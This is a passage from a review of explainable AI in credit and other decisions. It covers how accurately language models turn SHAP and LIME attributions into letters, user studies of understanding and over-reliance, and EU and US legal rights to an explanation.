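This text fails all three checks. Pratama and Tseng sensibly recommend sending a template text whenever a check fails. They add that the checks need no further language model and take microseconds. That is true of the comparison, but something first has to work out which direction a sentence implies, and Musicco and colleagues' phrase-matching program did this very badly.

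The audit covers one case and one small, old model, and Pratama and Tseng stress that it doesn't show how often such texts fail. They still conclude that a carefully constrained prompt isn't enough to keep a text faithful. Their case is weak evidence for this because the prompt they print is quite loose. It doesn't tell the model to use only the listed features, and it lacks the ban on jargon and numbers that they describe elsewhere in the paper.

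### Five models and 400 unfavourable decisions

A November 2026 study by Van den Bulck and colleagues measures how often explanations written by language models fail. They trained classifiers on four datasets and took 100 unfavourable decisions from each: German loan refusals, promotions denied to Saudi employees, assignments of Portuguese students to remedial classes, and rejections by American law schools. Only the loan refusals correspond to what the data were collected for. The other three kinds of decision are hypothetical. Five language models each explained all 400 decisions, using the top three SHAP features.

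A sixth language model, from a company that made none of the other five, then extracted the ranks, signs and values. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand, and 94 were entirely correct.

| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
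| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In the best result for signs, at most about four letters in a hundred contained a reversed direction. The two smallest models got more than one direction in five wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better than any of these.

In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods", because the statement sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. The two smallest models made this error on between 51% and 59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three of phi-2's reversals were also errors of this kind.

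For the German loans, three values caused 43% of the sign errors: no current account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. All three sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

But these values probably sound bad only because the labels are wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite the old version of the German data, whose coding errors had already spoiled the text that Forrest and colleagues tested. In the corrected version, "no current account" is the best kind of account, "no or unknown savings" is savings of at least 1,000 marks, and a "critical" history means that the applicant had repaid all loans at this bank on time. GPT-4o mini's reading of the labels was reasonable, but the labels didn't describe the applicants. The stronger models' letters matched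 the SHAP values, but somebody with a healthy account would still have read that having no account had helped them.

The design of the test also encouraged some errors. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing the year. They still had to take remedial classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% probability of failing, to get enough unfavourable decisions. The best explanation would have been that the threshold was very low, but two of the models described favourable features as risks instead. Some students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

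GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. It told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their real answer with the most common one among promoted employees.

Other tests of modest models have gone much better. Musicco and colleagues gave two open models, with 31 and 35 billion parameters, a single plain prompt about diabetes and stroke predictions. A language model read the resulting texts, and agreement on signs was 0.995 and 1. Unlike the letters in the other study, these texts could quote the SHAP values, and the prompts didn't ask for a letter justifying a refusal. Error rates therefore depend on the task as well as the model, so a bank would have to measure its own.

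### Differences between groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether some groups of people get worse explanations than others. None of the classifiers used protected attributes such as sex, age or race, but the profile given to a language model might include them. To test whether the model responded to these attributes, the researchers generated each letter with them shown, hidden, and changed to another value.

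They found 59 statistically significant differences: 19 in accuracy, 34 in which features the letters mentioned, and 6 in tone. They corrected for multiple tests within several hundred small batches, not across the whole study, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The clearest differences have two kinds of cause.

The first is that people in different groups have different feature values. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in a Saudi employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. About 53% of the women had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees, and changing their stated age made almost no difference. Hiding protected attributes doesn't help,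 because the error depends on the employee's experience.

The second cause is the attribute itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best sign accuracy, sometimes added that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". It did so for 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate for those applicants fell to 10%.

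This disclaimer is true, but it takes up room in a 250-word letter. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when race was shown and 28% when it was hidden. There were only three such features, so 50 letters contained 22 mentions of them when race was shown and 42 when it was hidden, an average difference of 0.4 features per letter.

GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of letters to students in poor health and 2% of letters to the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the classifier didn't use health.

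The differences in tone were small. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's letters to boys averaged 0.37 and its letters to girls 0.44. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered the average for their letters to 0.36. The score is a rough measure because it counts positive and negative words from a list designed for product reviews.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant differences between groups when they used the two strongest models and hid the protected attributes. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, invented values in 20 of 38 cases when the attributes were hidden, compared with six when they were shown. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may therefore send those customers less accurate letters.

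### Telling a better story

Several of these researchers think that a list of features isn't a real explanation, even when it is written in full sentences. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) distinguish descriptions, which state what influenced a prediction, from narratives, which explain why it happened. They argue that a narrative should have a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. They offer seven automatic measures of these qualities, none of which tests whether the text is true.

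One measure, the fluency-diversity rate, is

(share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

where perplexity is how surprising a language model finds the text. Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless paragraph, with sentences such as "the model works, and the final decision stands", to show that ordinary measures of text quality are easy to fool. Their figures for this paragraph are 0.94 for distinct word pairs and 17.37 for perplexity, which give a rate of 0.31. Their example of a good narrative also gets 0.31, so at least one of the new measures is just as easy to fool.

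Their comparison of existing systems includes the case of a 22-year-old renter who asked for 3,632 in credit. The classifier rated this applicant a good risk. GPT-4.1 wrote all three texts below from the same SHAP values.

| | Credit amount | Age | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | towards bad risk | towards good risk | towards good risk |
| Explingo without example texts | towards bad risk | towards bad risk | towards bad risk |
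| Explingo with narrative rules | towards bad risk | towards good risk | towards bad risk |
| XAIstories | towards good risk | towards bad risk | towards bad risk |

XAIstories, from Martens and colleagues' 2025 paper, got all three directions wrong, partly by implication. Its text included the suggestion that asking for a large amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability". Yet XAIstories and a variant of it had the best average scores for narrative quality. This is only one case, but it shows that a text can work well as a story while reversing the evidence.

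The template system in the comparison, which scored worst as narrative, kept the signs from the SHAP table. But in its output, the statement that the credit amount "has a positive influence on the prediction" came just after a prediction of good risk, so a reader would probably think the amount had helped.

A SHAP value shows how much a feature moved the score but not why, so a language model asked for causes and effects has to fill in the reason from general knowledge. Checks of rank, sign and value do not cover those reasons. *An Agentic Approach* considered using perplexity to judge how plausible a text was, but dropped it after a pilot test gave uninformative results.

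Adapting a text to its readers can also change what it claims. Musicco and colleagues built XstrAI, a system that explains the same prediction to clinicians, data scientists and patients. One language model plans each text, a second writes it and a third reviews it. The table shows how well the texts agree with the SHAP values on a scale from 0 to 1, again with a language model reading the texts.

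| Text | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt, for patients | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |

The patient texts leave out values by design. They also list features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, an average of 0.6 places higher. This order is reasonable in advice, but a patient may mistake the first item for the most important cause.

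The drop in sign agreement is more worrying, and Musicco and colleagues don't explain it. Some texts may just be vague about direction. One draft listed every feature under the heading "Why the model said that", although high blood pressure and gender had pushed the prediction the other way. The reviewing model caught that mistake, but it may have missed others. Simple language doesn't have to lose the signs, since a single prompt asking for a patient-friendly text preserved almost all of them.

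Three other language models, acting as judges, still ranked XstrAI's patient texts above all the alternatives, including the more faithful single-prompt version. They seem to have given more weight to how well a text suits its audience than to how well it matches the attributions. The human test had only five readers per audience, too few to settle the matter.

### Faithful text about unfaithful weights

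A text that passes every check may still be wrong about the classifier, because the checks compare it only with the attributions. For example, a letter based on LIME's misleading income weight for the applicant earning £72,100 would pass the checks for rank, sign and value.

A revision loop would even enforce the error. If the language model correctly wrote that her income had made no difference, the checker would report a mistake and the next draft would contain the false claim.

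Attributions can also describe the classifier accurately and still mislead readers about the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an earlier default has almost no attribution, ranking sixteenth of 17 features. The loan grade, which already reflects the applicant's credit history, ranks second. A letter based on the attributions would therefore mention the grade but omit the earlier default reflected in it.

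The classifier's output may itself be unstable. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs by about 1%, the predicted probability of default moved by 7.8 percentage points on average. An accurate letter about one application could be out of date if the applicant got a small pay rise.

The letter about the 48-month loan scored 100% for rank, sign and value. Its most useful sentence for the applicant was the advice to ask for a loan of closer to 18 months. None of the three measures covers that advice. Testing it would take one query to the classifier, with the same application but a shorter loan.

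## What lay users understand, and what the interface hides

The refused applicant can misunderstand her letter even when it matches the attributions and the attributions match the classifier. She did so when she assumed that paying off her debts would get her the loan. Only experiments with people can show what readers believe, and these experiments measure at least four different outcomes.

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask the applicant |
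|---|---|
| Feeling that she understands | How well do you understand the decision, from 1 to 7? |
| Answering questions correctly | Which feature counted most against you? |
| Predicting the classifier | Would the bank also refuse somebody with your debts but no missed payment? |
| Relying on the classifier only when it is right | Do you accept this decision? (The researcher includes some wrong decisions.) |

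An explanation that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. In Forrest and colleagues' test, people who read the text felt more confident than people who saw the table, but they found fewer of the points in the applicant's favour.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they understand bicycles and tides better than they do, and many notice the gap only when they try to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion.

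Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part under a moderator's supervision, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. Most participants had no practical knowledge of AI, though all the crowd workers had to have a degree. They played private lenders on a fictional website. A random forest had predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with each cell coloured according to its SHAP value.

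After exploring the spreadsheet, the participants described in writing how the classifier worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Rating given after | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
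| Writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Between exploring the SHAP values and seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their ratings. The crowd workers ended up less sure of themselves than before they saw any explanation.

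The last drop is not very surprising, since people who learn they got five out of eight questions wrong will probably reconsider. The drop after writing a description is better evidence of an illusion, because participants had not yet received any feedback. This drop was significant only in the moderated group, who spent much longer on the task.

The experiment also can't show whether SHAP helped people predict the classifier's output, because every participant had seen the SHAP values before answering the questions. The questions were about the classifier in general, while each SHAP explanation covers one borrower. But people do generalise from single cases. One participant decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, having overlooked the effect of another feature.

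### Answering questions about the explanation

When someone misunderstands a LIME explanation, the fault may lie with the surrogate, the wording, or the reader. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) ruled out the surrogate as a cause by explaining a logistic regression and a small decision tree. Both models were simple enough to read, so they could check that every explanation was exactly right. They did not use LIME or SHAP, but one of their displays was a bar chart of the kind both methods made popular.

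Their 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four kinds of explanation for predictions about the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only the first. For example, the bar chart showed how much each measurement mattered to the model overall, but not in which direction, so it was impossible to infer whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

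| Explanation | Judged the settled statement correctly | Recognised that the other couldn't be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two features change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures come from the paper's regression coefficients.) The two displays people understood best were also the ones they read too much into. Guessing among the three possible answers would have scored 33% in the last column, so people did worse than chance on three of the four explanations.

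People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were significantly more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one. The participants who did best on the settled statements did no better than the others on the unsettled ones.

The test may explain part of this. People may assume that a question has an answer and so avoid "cannot infer", which was never correct for the first statement and always correct for the second. Some participants probably also knew that excess weight is a risk factor for diabetes and answered from that knowledge. Their belief might have been true of the model, but they could not have inferred it from the chart.

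A LIME chart shows directions, so it would prevent this mistake. But it doesn't show, for example, whether removing the feature with the largest weight would change the decision.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its outputs. Researchers call this simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two forms. In forward simulation, people study some cases with the classifier's predictions, then predict its output for new cases. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case and its prediction, then predict the output for an altered version of that case.

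Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, people saw explanations for different cases from the ones they had to predict, because a LIME explanation more or less reveals the output for its own case. The researchers also chose cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who simply worked out the true answer would therefore do no better than chance.

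The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they weren't lay users. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000. Before seeing the explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for the reviews and 71% for the table.

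| Explanation | Change for the table (percentage points) | Change for the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Four methods together | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's improvement on tabular data was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation on two kinds of data. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would look this good about 13% of the time. Each comparison also relied on only about four people. The result is therefore encouraging but limited evidence that LIME helps people with some technical training predict a classifier's behavior. The participants also saw more information than most letters contain, including the surrogate's intercept and output.

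One of the reviews suggests why LIME did worse on text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, with an intercept of 0.91, so the explanation gave readers no reason to expect the change. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME missed words that were necessary for the prediction.

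Another likely reason is that LIME deletes words, while this test replaced them. Even a perfect account of what happens when "human" is removed would not show the effect of adding "devoid". For tabular data, LIME does replace one value with another, which is closer to what the participants had to imagine.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, including the reviews, where it hardly helped. The ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly, though the data were too sparse to rule out a weak relationship.

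Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that these models can predict the output without using the explanations. Such predictions provide no evidence of what a person would learn from the explanations.

### Relying on the classifier only when it is right

A loan officer who can overrule a classifier should do so only when it is wrong. Many studies have found that people make more accurate decisions when a classifier explains its predictions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they reviewed, the classifier alone would have been more accurate than the people using it.

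In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the classifier 87.0%, and people with the classifier's help 74.6%. Somebody who followed the classifier in a random 65% of cases and otherwise used their own judgement would also be right about 74.6% of the time. When a classifier is this much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often, including a false explanation, will raise their accuracy.

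Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the classifier and people performed about equally well. Crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that LIME identified as supporting the classifier's prediction.

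| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| People who saw the prediction and the classifier's confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME's highlights | 88% |

On the beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions, people working with the classifier did better than either did alone, but the highlights added no further improvement. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the classifier's answer made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people who saw the highlights did about 5% better when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were so obvious that people learned to rely on the classifier less.

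The confidence score was already a good warning of mistakes. In each set of reviews, the classifier made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. LIME's highlights don't provide this warning, because a wrong prediction also has words that support it. If a review begins with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting the praise makes a wrong positive prediction look well founded.

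The written explanations for the logic questions were unrelated to how the classifier worked. One of the researchers shortened a textbook's explanations of the correct answers and made up arguments for the wrong ones. When the classifier recommended a wrong answer, people were less accurate with these explanations than with only its confidence. A letter that gives plausible reasons for wrongly refusing a loan could have the same effect on a loan officer.

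Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. Among those who judged beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights hand-picked by a researcher found the classifier's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The highlights did not significantly improve accuracy.

These participants had advantages that a loan officer lacks. They could read the review and judge for themselves, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

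| Study | Explanation method | Participants | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | SHAP | Mostly lay, well educated | Feeling, predicting |
| Xuan and colleagues | Neither LIME nor SHAP | Mostly lay | Answering |
| Hase and Bansal | LIME and four others | Students with some technical training | Predicting |
| Bansal and colleagues | LIME for reviews, handwritten arguments for logic questions | Crowd workers | Relying |

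None of these experiments tested whether lay users could predict the classifier's output after seeing a LIME explanation, and none explained a real refusal to the person it affected.

### Which features and which evidence to show

The designer of a letter or a screen decides how many features to show, and that choice can mislead readers. Xuan and colleagues' most successful display was a chart of two features, which the researchers picked at random from those that had any importance. They asked participants whether these were the two most influential features for the person concerned, and only about a quarter recognised that they couldn't tell from the chart. If readers assume that every feature shown is important, a bank that lists only the features an applicant can change may mislead her about why it refused her.

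Chromik and colleagues left a cell uncoloured if its feature changed the predicted risk by less than one percentage point. This keeps a spreadsheet readable, but a reader can't tell a small effect from none, and several small effects can add up.

Designers also decide whether to show evidence against the prediction, such as a refused applicant's eight years in one job. Bansal and colleagues first highlighted the words supporting both answers, then tried an "adaptive explanation" that did so only when the classifier's confidence was below its median. The adaptive version made people less inclined to agree with the classifier when its confidence was low. It didn't significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because doubting a prediction is easier than finding the right answer.

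LIME makes it awkward to compare classes because each surrogate explains only one. The same patch of a photograph may support two classes, and a user who sees two separate explanations has to work out how they relate (Sokol and Flach, 2020, *LIMEtree*). LIMEtree fits one small decision tree to the probabilities of several classes at once.

They also give an example of what highlighted patches conceal. A neural network recognised an Eskimo dog in a photograph with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was still 77%, and revealing the second raised it only to 81%. Somebody who saw both patches highlighted would naturally think the network needed both, although the first was almost enough on its own.

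A low R² might alert an expert to a problem like this, but it would mean little to most lay users. They would learn more from a sentence such as "The first patch alone was almost enough", which takes one query to check. A confidence score can't replace a measure of fit, because LIME's surrogate can fit a classifier badly even when the classifier gives its prediction 94% confidence.

### Colours, numbers and stories

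Colour directs attention. Chromik and colleagues used red for features that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it, with stronger shades for larger effects. Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They scanned the spreadsheet for cells that looked out of place, and one realised from an unusually strong colour that the features must interact. This is an advantage over a list of sentences. But when describing the classifier, some participants relied on remembered colours and on rules they had made up from a few cases.

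In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the highlights matched the colour of the button for the answer they supported. This makes the display easy to follow but may also make that answer more tempting.

A designer who explains a prediction in text must choose between precision and flow. Cedro and Martens also present the 22-year-old renter's SHAP values as both a description and a narrative. The description lists every value, while the narrative leaves the values out and gives their directions in words, calling the applicant's age "the strongest counterweight" to the loan amount. Readers of the narrative can't see that age (−0.12) almost cancelled out the loan amount (+0.13).

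Whether charts or narratives work better depends on what researchers measure. Cedro and Martens list several earlier user studies that assessed, among other things, how convincing, easy, satisfying and usable written explanations were, and how confident people felt. These are reasonable things to want from a written explanation, but Hase and Bansal's ratings show that people can like an explanation without being able to predict anything from it. A better comparison would present the same attributions to one group as charts and to another as narratives, then ask both groups what the classifier would do next.

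### Context and detail on request

Lay users often lack background knowledge that designers assume they have. In Bove, Aigrain and colleagues' *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (2022), 80 people without expertise in machine learning or insurance used four versions of a website that explained the price of car insurance. The basic version showed how much each feature had affected the price, and the other three added one or both of two kinds of help.

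The first was context. The website explained how the pricing system worked, how to read the explanation, why an insurer would care about each feature, and which outside factors did or didn't matter. People may assume, for example, that everything they enter in a form affects the price, even their name and phone number.

The second, exploration, let people rearrange the list of features and see how other values of each feature would have changed the price. This was meant to correct the belief that a particular car adds the same amount to everybody's premium. Someone who believes this has mistaken a local explanation for a global one, as many of Chromik and colleagues' participants were tempted to do.

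Context made people significantly more satisfied, and its effect on their understanding came close to significance. Exploration also made them more satisfied, but Bove and colleagues report no clear gain in understanding. Combining the two brought no extra benefit. Adding context therefore seems more promising than adding exploration, though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

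The examples of other values are still useful if they come from the pricing model itself, because then they don't depend on a surrogate.

### Explanations in a chat

A chat lets people ask for what they want to know without learning the names of explanation methods. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that interprets a question, runs the appropriate explanation method and replies in ordinary language. In the evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and 85% of machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure preference and don't show whether the healthcare workers would notice a wrong prediction, although Slack and colleagues regard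 them as proof that the system is highly effective.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested that more directly by asking 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a first decision from a profile with eleven features. They then saw the classifier's advice, with or without explanations depending on their group, and could change their decision. Comparing the two decisions shows how much the advice influenced participants and whether the changes were correct.

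Some participants could look up explanations on a dashboard, while others got them through a chat. In one version of the chat, a language model handled the conversation. The explanations came from five methods, each of which answers a different kind of question:

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| How does a feature affect creditworthiness in general? | A chart of the average effect |
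| Which features mattered most for this prediction? | SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | A counterfactual |
| What would happen with different values? | The classifier's prediction for the new profile |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | A path through a decision tree |

The chat improved people's understanding and trust slightly compared with the dashboard. But users of both followed the classifier too often when it was wrong, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that both interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding, and that fluent replies made the explanations seem more plausible. That fits Chromik and colleagues' results, but the experiment did not isolate these causes.

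The language models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes about the attributions, but people can still rely too much on a wrong prediction even if the explanation describes it accurately.

A chatbot's answers are also only as reliable as their source. Sokol and Flach warn that an interactive interface around a fixed explanation gives an "illusion of customisability". Suppose the refused applicant asks a chatbot, "Would you have lent to me if I had no debts?" A chatbot that has only her attributions might answer yes, because debts counted most against her. One that can query the classifier would get a score of 38 for her without debts, and answer no. Both replies could sound equally friendly and confident, so she can't tell which kind of chatbot she is using unless the bank tells her.

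### Explanations and the decision to appeal

For a person subject to a decision, relying on the classifier means accepting the outcome. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, described an experiment on this by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third got no explanation.

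On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers think explanations build trust by making the process seem fair and, above all, by making people feel respected. On average, people moved from distrust to a roughly neutral view, but they still leaned towards appealing the decision.

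The last two rows may be the most important comparison. An explanation of the recommendation reduced the intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and a general description of the AI, which contains nothing about why this person lost, reduced it by 0.80. Most of the effect therefore seems not to depend on information that would help someone judge whether the ruling was right.

That matters if the ruling or the explanation is wrong. The participants couldn't check what they read, so a false explanation that sounded equally reasonable would probably have reassured them just as much. As the press release describes it, the experiment didn't test this.

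A lower average also doesn't show whether an explanation has done any good. Imagine 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and suppose that half of all the losers appeal when they get no explanation. Two different explanations could each cut the number of appeals to 400:

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 |
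| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 40 | 360 |
| An explanation that helps people spot errors | 80 | 320 |

With the reassuring explanation, 60 wrong rulings go unchallenged instead of 50. With the other, only 20 do.

An inaccurate explanation could be worse than a merely reassuring one. Suppose the AI counted somebody else's conviction against a defendant, but the explanation cites an unstable employment history. The defendant has no reason to check the criminal record. Any appeal will probably be about the employment history, and the court may correctly find that history accurate and leave the ruling in place.

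*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest rulings: it helps correct errors, and it respects their dignity. The Dublin experiment suggests that explanations can make people feel respected. To test whether explanations also help correct errors, researchers would have to include some wrong rulings and inaccurate explanations, then compare who appeals and on what grounds.

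## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

In European data protection law, an explanation is mainly meant to help people contest a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles anyone subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit score.

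### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that this was a trade secret. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that later handled the case, the score it sent her suggested very good credit, although the assessment used to refuse her rated her unable to afford the contract.

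An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but CK received no further information. An expert appointed to work out what the company had to tell her listed four things: the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. At the invented bank, these would be the points table and the applicant's own details. The expert also wanted CK to see other scores calculated with the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that she could check the company's answer.

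The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, in plain and clear language, however complex the calculation. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

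If the actual assessment differed from the one the company had told CK about, the company must explain how it reached the actual one. The Court therefore requires the explanation to be faithful as well as readable. But it did not give CK a general right to see other people's scores. When a company claims that information is a trade secret or concerns other people, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

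### Would LIME's weights be enough?

The judgment doesn't discuss LIME or any other explanation method. The words "actually applied" are a difficulty for LIME because its surrogate plays no part in the decision. That alone shouldn't rule LIME out, since any short explanation simplifies and the Court did not want the full calculation. A bigger problem is that LIME can misstate what the classifier did, as it did with the £72,100 applicant's income. In the late-fee example, a letter could even name information the bank's classifier had ignored, although the Court requires that people can understand which of their data the company used.

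The bank could follow the Court's suggestion more directly by querying its classifier. It might write to the original applicant:

> We used your debts, payment record, income and time in your current job. Your risk score was 52, and we refuse applications that score 36 or more. Without the missed payment you would have scored 40, and with debts of £10,000 or less you would have scored 38. With both changes you would have scored 26, and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if your income had been at least £80,000.

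None of this comes from LIME. If the classifier uses hundreds of features, LIME could help the bank decide which changes to test, but the letter should report the classifier's outputs for those changes.

### Other rights in the EU

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring in 2023, so a score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Two newer laws also cover some cases in which a person makes the final decision.

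| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Somebody uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

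The Consumer Credit Directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026. The right to a review is particularly useful because an applicant can ask for one without first finding the error herself.

The AI Act classifies most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so a postponement could affect it too. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

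Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which LIME can't supply. If a loan officer overruled the classifier or relied on a document that wasn't in its input, even perfectly faithful LIME weights would explain only the classifier's score.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, applicants are entitled to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just write that an applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was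 too short.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. The other compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. For the invented bank, suppose that "only just passed" means a risk score of 30 to 35, and that the features vary independently. The refused applicant's extra risk points are then:

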